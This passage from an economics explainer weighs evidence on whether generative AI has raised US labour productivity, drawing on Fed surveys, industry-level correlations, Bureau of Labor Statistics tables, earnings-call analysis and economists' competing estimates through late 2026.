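Prices therefore matter as much as hours. Suppose a design studio sells 100 leaflets at $10 each, and AI lets the same staff make 200, which sell for $5 each. Sales are still $1,000. If the price index records that the price of leaflets has halved, measured output correctly doubles. If the index misses the fall, the statistics show no gain.

Serdar Ozkan, Kalyani's colleague at the St. Louis Fed, suggests that AI may be producing real gains that can't be seen in the data, because whatever it makes abundant loses value. Lichtenberg describes this as falling prices cancelling the gain. Falling prices can cancel a gain in revenue, but with a correct price index they wouldn't cancel a gain in measured output. Ozkan's argument is stronger for quality and free substitutes. For example, if a shop owner makes leaflets with a chatbot instead of paying a studio, the studio's sales disappear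 from the figures and nobody records the owner's leaflets.

Productivity in legal work is especially hard to measure because so much of it is billed by the hour. Suppose a firm charges $400 an hour and AI cuts the time for a memo from ten hours to seven, reducing the client's bill from $4,000 to $2,800. If the price index tracks hourly rates, it doesn't change, so the firm's measured output falls by 30% along with its hours, and its productivity appears flat. If the index tracks the price of a memo, measured output stays the same while hours fall by 30%, so measured productivity rises by 43%.

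Government services usually have no market price, so US statisticians value most of them at what they cost to produce, and the largest cost is wages. If Pennsylvania's staff used the time they saved to issue 10% more permits for the same pay, this method would record no extra output. It would also miss better feedback from a public school teacher, which changes neither the number of pupils nor the school's budget. The headline US productivity figure covers only the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government agencies and public schools.

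### Time saved and productivity growth by industry

Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard have made the most direct attempt to connect workers' time savings with official productivity statistics. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that asks employed people every quarter how much they use AI, according to The FRED Blog. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that the survey also breaks down use by occupation and industry.

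MacroBusiness' *Is AI a productivity disaster?* (2025) quotes a calculation that divides the time each generative AI user saved in the previous week by the hours that person worked that week. In November 2024 the average was 5.4%, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Including people who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4% of all hours. Users must therefore have worked about 26% of the hours (1.4 / 5.4).

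Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reports another of their results, that workers are 33% more productive in each hour in which they use AI. An hour with AI then saves a third of an hour, so saving 2.2 hours takes about six and a half hours of use. The three factors multiply as in the retailer's case:

26% of hours worked by users × 16% of those hours with AI × 33% gain = 1.4%.

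Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimate in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that the resulting rise in productivity across the whole workforce is 1.1%, slightly less than if every saved hour had become output. The estimate relies on self-reported time savings, which the trials in English schools suggest people tend to overestimate. However, AI use, AI-assisted hours and time saved have all risen steadily since the survey began.

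The St. Louis Fed team then compared workers' reported time savings with productivity growth across industries. They removed each industry's past trend from its productivity growth so that usual fast growth wouldn't count as a gain. According to SmartBrief's summary, industries with time savings one percentage point higher had productivity growth about 2.7 points higher on average.

This supports the view that the reported savings are real, but the number is too large for saved time alone to explain. If workers save 1% of their hours and fill them with equal work, output rises by about 1%. The other 1.7 points must come from something else. AI may help companies in ways that workers don't count as saved time, such as better products. Or the industries whose staff use AI most, such as software, may have done well after 2022 for other reasons. Removing the past trend can't correct for other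 changes that happened as AI arrived.

In a bulletin, Kansas City Fed economists Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller found a similar pattern with a different measure of AI use. They took quarterly labour productivity by industry from the Chicago Fed and the share of firms using AI from the Census Bureau's survey. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher. Differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

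This result would be even harder to believe than the St. Louis one if it were read as cause and effect. If adopters and non-adopters were of similar size, it would mean that using AI raised a firm's annual productivity growth by about 20 percentage points. No study of an ordinary workplace has found an average gain close to that across a whole company. Çakır Melek and Miller call the relationship suggestive and note that productive industries may simply be quicker to adopt AI.

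They then asked whether the industries that use AI most also account for the rise in national productivity growth. Here the relationship almost disappears, with AI use explaining less than 3% of the variation in those contributions. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than the information sector's, although manufacturers report less AI use. An industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth, so a small industry can improve quickly without changing the total much.

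The gains were also very uneven. Çakır Melek and Miller added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest and found that the weakest industries, together about 64% of the economy, contributed no net growth between autumn 2022 and mid-2025. Retail, information, real estate and professional services contributed most, but the same four had led before the pandemic, when AI could hardly have been the reason.

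### The official figures for 2025

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published productivity for 30 service industries in 2025. It rose in 15 of them.

| Industry | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | +12.9% | +12.1% | −0.7% |
| Long-distance railways | +11.3% | +2.3% | −8.0% |
| Travel arrangement and reservations | +7.4% | +6.3% | −1.1% |
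| Newspaper publishers | +4.4% | −5.6% | −9.6% |
| Commercial banking | +3.2% | +2.9% | −0.3% |
| Medical laboratories | +2.1% | +3.0% | +0.8% |
| Engineering services | −0.2% | +2.6% | +2.8% |
| Couriers | −8.5% | −6.5% | +2.2% |

Recent productivity growth at software publishers is not unusual for the industry, although they look like the best evidence for gains from AI. Programmers adopted AI early, and in 2025 the industry's output grew by 12% while hours fell. But productivity grew by only 4.0% in 2024, so the average for the two years is about 8.4%, below the long-run average of 9.7% a year. AI may still have helped in 2025.

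Other large gains have little obvious connection with chatbots. Railways carried slightly more with far fewer working hours, and newspapers' productivity rose because they cut hours faster than their output fell. Engineering firms showed no improvement, although their staff do plenty of the writing and calculation that AI can help with.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' other releases are similarly mixed. *Productivity* reports that in 2025 productivity rose by 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail, and that it rose in 39 of 80 manufacturing industries. AI could have contributed in retail, where many companies build OpenAI's models into their own software, but retailers can also raise output per hour with self-checkouts, better warehouses or a shift to online sales.

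### What executives tell investors

Executives might notice gains before statisticians do. Ozkan, Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan examined about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Lichtenberg reports that the calls came from 5,198 listed US companies between 2000 and 2025, and that the researchers used an AI model to find sentences about productivity and AI.

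By the end of 2025, about 15% of the discussion of productivity concerned AI, up from almost nothing before ChatGPT. But about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity described gains executives expected rather than gains already made, a share that has been steady since 2023. If companies had been achieving the gains they expected, more of these sentences should describe achieved gains by now.

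Executives have reasons to sound optimistic in front of investors, and 95% of the remarks that described AI's effect said productivity was rising, compared with 75% of remarks on other topics. This makes the shortage of claims about past gains more significant, because a manager with a good result would want to mention it. Still, new companies and new uses keep joining the discussion, and their remarks will tend to be about the future. The continued shortage of claims about past gains is therefore compatible with some early adopters having gained.

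The companies that spoke favourably about AI also raised their spending on research and equipment, a link the team had not found when it first looked in 2024. The San Francisco Fed found the same link, but mostly among the largest technology companies, which build the infrastructure for AI. Their spending shows that they expect to sell a lot of AI, but not that their customers have become more productive.

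### The dispute over the productivity pickup

US labour productivity grew by 2.2% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Economists agree that growth picked up but disagree on how much AI contributed. The question matters partly because of monetary policy, since an economy with faster productivity growth can expand further before prices rise. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that AI had made workers "a bit more productive".

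Brynjolfsson, who led the customer support study, thinks AI is already boosting US productivity, and some of the data fit this view. Çakır Melek and Miller found that productivity grew about 2.5% a year from autumn 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to mid-2025, twice the pre-pandemic rate in the same data. The official productivity figures for 2024 and 2025 also rose after the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked and left output unchanged. This revision helped raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

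Furman also sees a modest contribution from AI. In July 2026, Furman said that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, but that it was not the whole explanation or necessarily the main one. Furman expects labour productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, well below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley predict.

Four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff make the main case against a large AI effect in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026.

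The timing supports them. Productivity is about 4.7% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at its old rate of 1.5% a year since 2019. ChatGPT did not exist for almost the first three of those years, and it took longer to reach many workplaces. Furman's half a point would explain about a tenth of the 4.7%, and Bick and colleagues' 1.1% about a quarter. The strong growth in Çakır Melek and Miller's study also starts from a low base, because US productivity fell in 2022.

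Total factor productivity also suggests that AI was not the main cause of the pickup. Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment, and companies have been investing heavily, particularly in data centres. Total factor productivity excludes this effect. Its growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). If AI had been the main cause, growth should have sped up as more people used it.

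Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, makes a stronger claim than the Fed's staff. He told Feng that total factor productivity explained none of the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and had turned negative in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's figures, which are positive for 2024 and 2025, though Mihov made a separate calculation and the result depends on how one measures capital.

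| Source | AI's contribution so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | 1.1% by late 2024 | Workers' reports of time saved |
| Furman | About 0.5% since 2019 | Judgement from national data |
| Carollo and colleagues | Small | Review of the evidence |
| Mihov | None visible | Calculation of total factor productivity |

The first three positions are fairly close. An effect of half a percent over several years is small, so Furman and the Fed's staff could both be right. They also agree about the future, as Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, takes a similar view in *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), but suspects that investment in AI is a bubble.

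Newer data have not settled the matter. On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labour productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, and it raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. These numbers weaken Mihov's claim of a slowdown in 2026. But the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, which means growth must have averaged only about 1.4% across the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The growth over the full year was about the same as the average since 2019, even though companies were using far more AI in 2026 than in most of those years.

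The data also cannot show an effect as small as the one Furman attributes to AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes one possible error. Statisticians correct their employment estimates with state unemployment insurance records, which leave out unauthorised immigrants. If those people are still working, the corrected figures undercount hours and overstate productivity. Missing half a percent of all hours would create an apparent gain as large as Furman's.

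### Where OpenAI's five fields appear

None of the five fields exactly matches an official industry, and none is among the 30 service industries the Bureau of Labor Statistics covered in August.

| Field | Nearest official category | Productivity evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Professional and technical services | Strong growth, much of it before ChatGPT |
| Legal services | Part of the same group | No separate figure in the Kansas City Fed's analysis |
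| Education | Private educational services | Up 11.3% in 2024, helped by bought-in services |
| Government services | Government | Outside the headline figure |
| Customer support | None | Spread across all industries |

Consulting is the sector where the industry statistics most plausibly show a gain. Total factor productivity in professional and technical services grew 2.5% a year from 2019 to 2024, among the fastest rates of 21 major industries, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026). Within this group, Çakır Melek and Miller traced the recent gains to computer systems design and "miscellaneous professional services". The second category includes management consultants, but also accountants, architects, advertising agencies and research laboratories, so its growth is consistent with AI helping consultants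 but also with AI helping only advertisers.

The same analysis combines legal services with the head offices of companies, so nobody can tell from it how law firms did. In August the bureau also stopped publishing productivity figures for accounting and tax preparation because its source data had changed.

The large rise in education's labour productivity is misleading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that labour productivity in educational services rose by 11.3% in 2024, more than the experiments with Aila or ChatGPT could explain. Output grew by 12.4%, but the combined inputs of labour, capital, energy, materials and services grew by 11.0%, mainly because the industry bought much more from outside. Output per unit of combined inputs therefore rose by only about 1.3% (1.124 / 1.110 = 1.013). Hiring contractors to do some of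 the work raises output per hour of a university's own staff, just as it raises a company's revenue per employee. The category also excludes public schools, where all the teachers in Gallup's survey work.

Customer support has the best workplace evidence of AI productivity gains, but its gains show up least in industry statistics. When a bank's support staff become faster, the gain is counted under banking, where it is a small part of a large total. When the bank hires a call centre abroad, US data don't include the hours worked there. Most of the workers in Brynjolfsson's study were abroad, so their employer could have needed far fewer support hours without any noticeable change in US output per hour.
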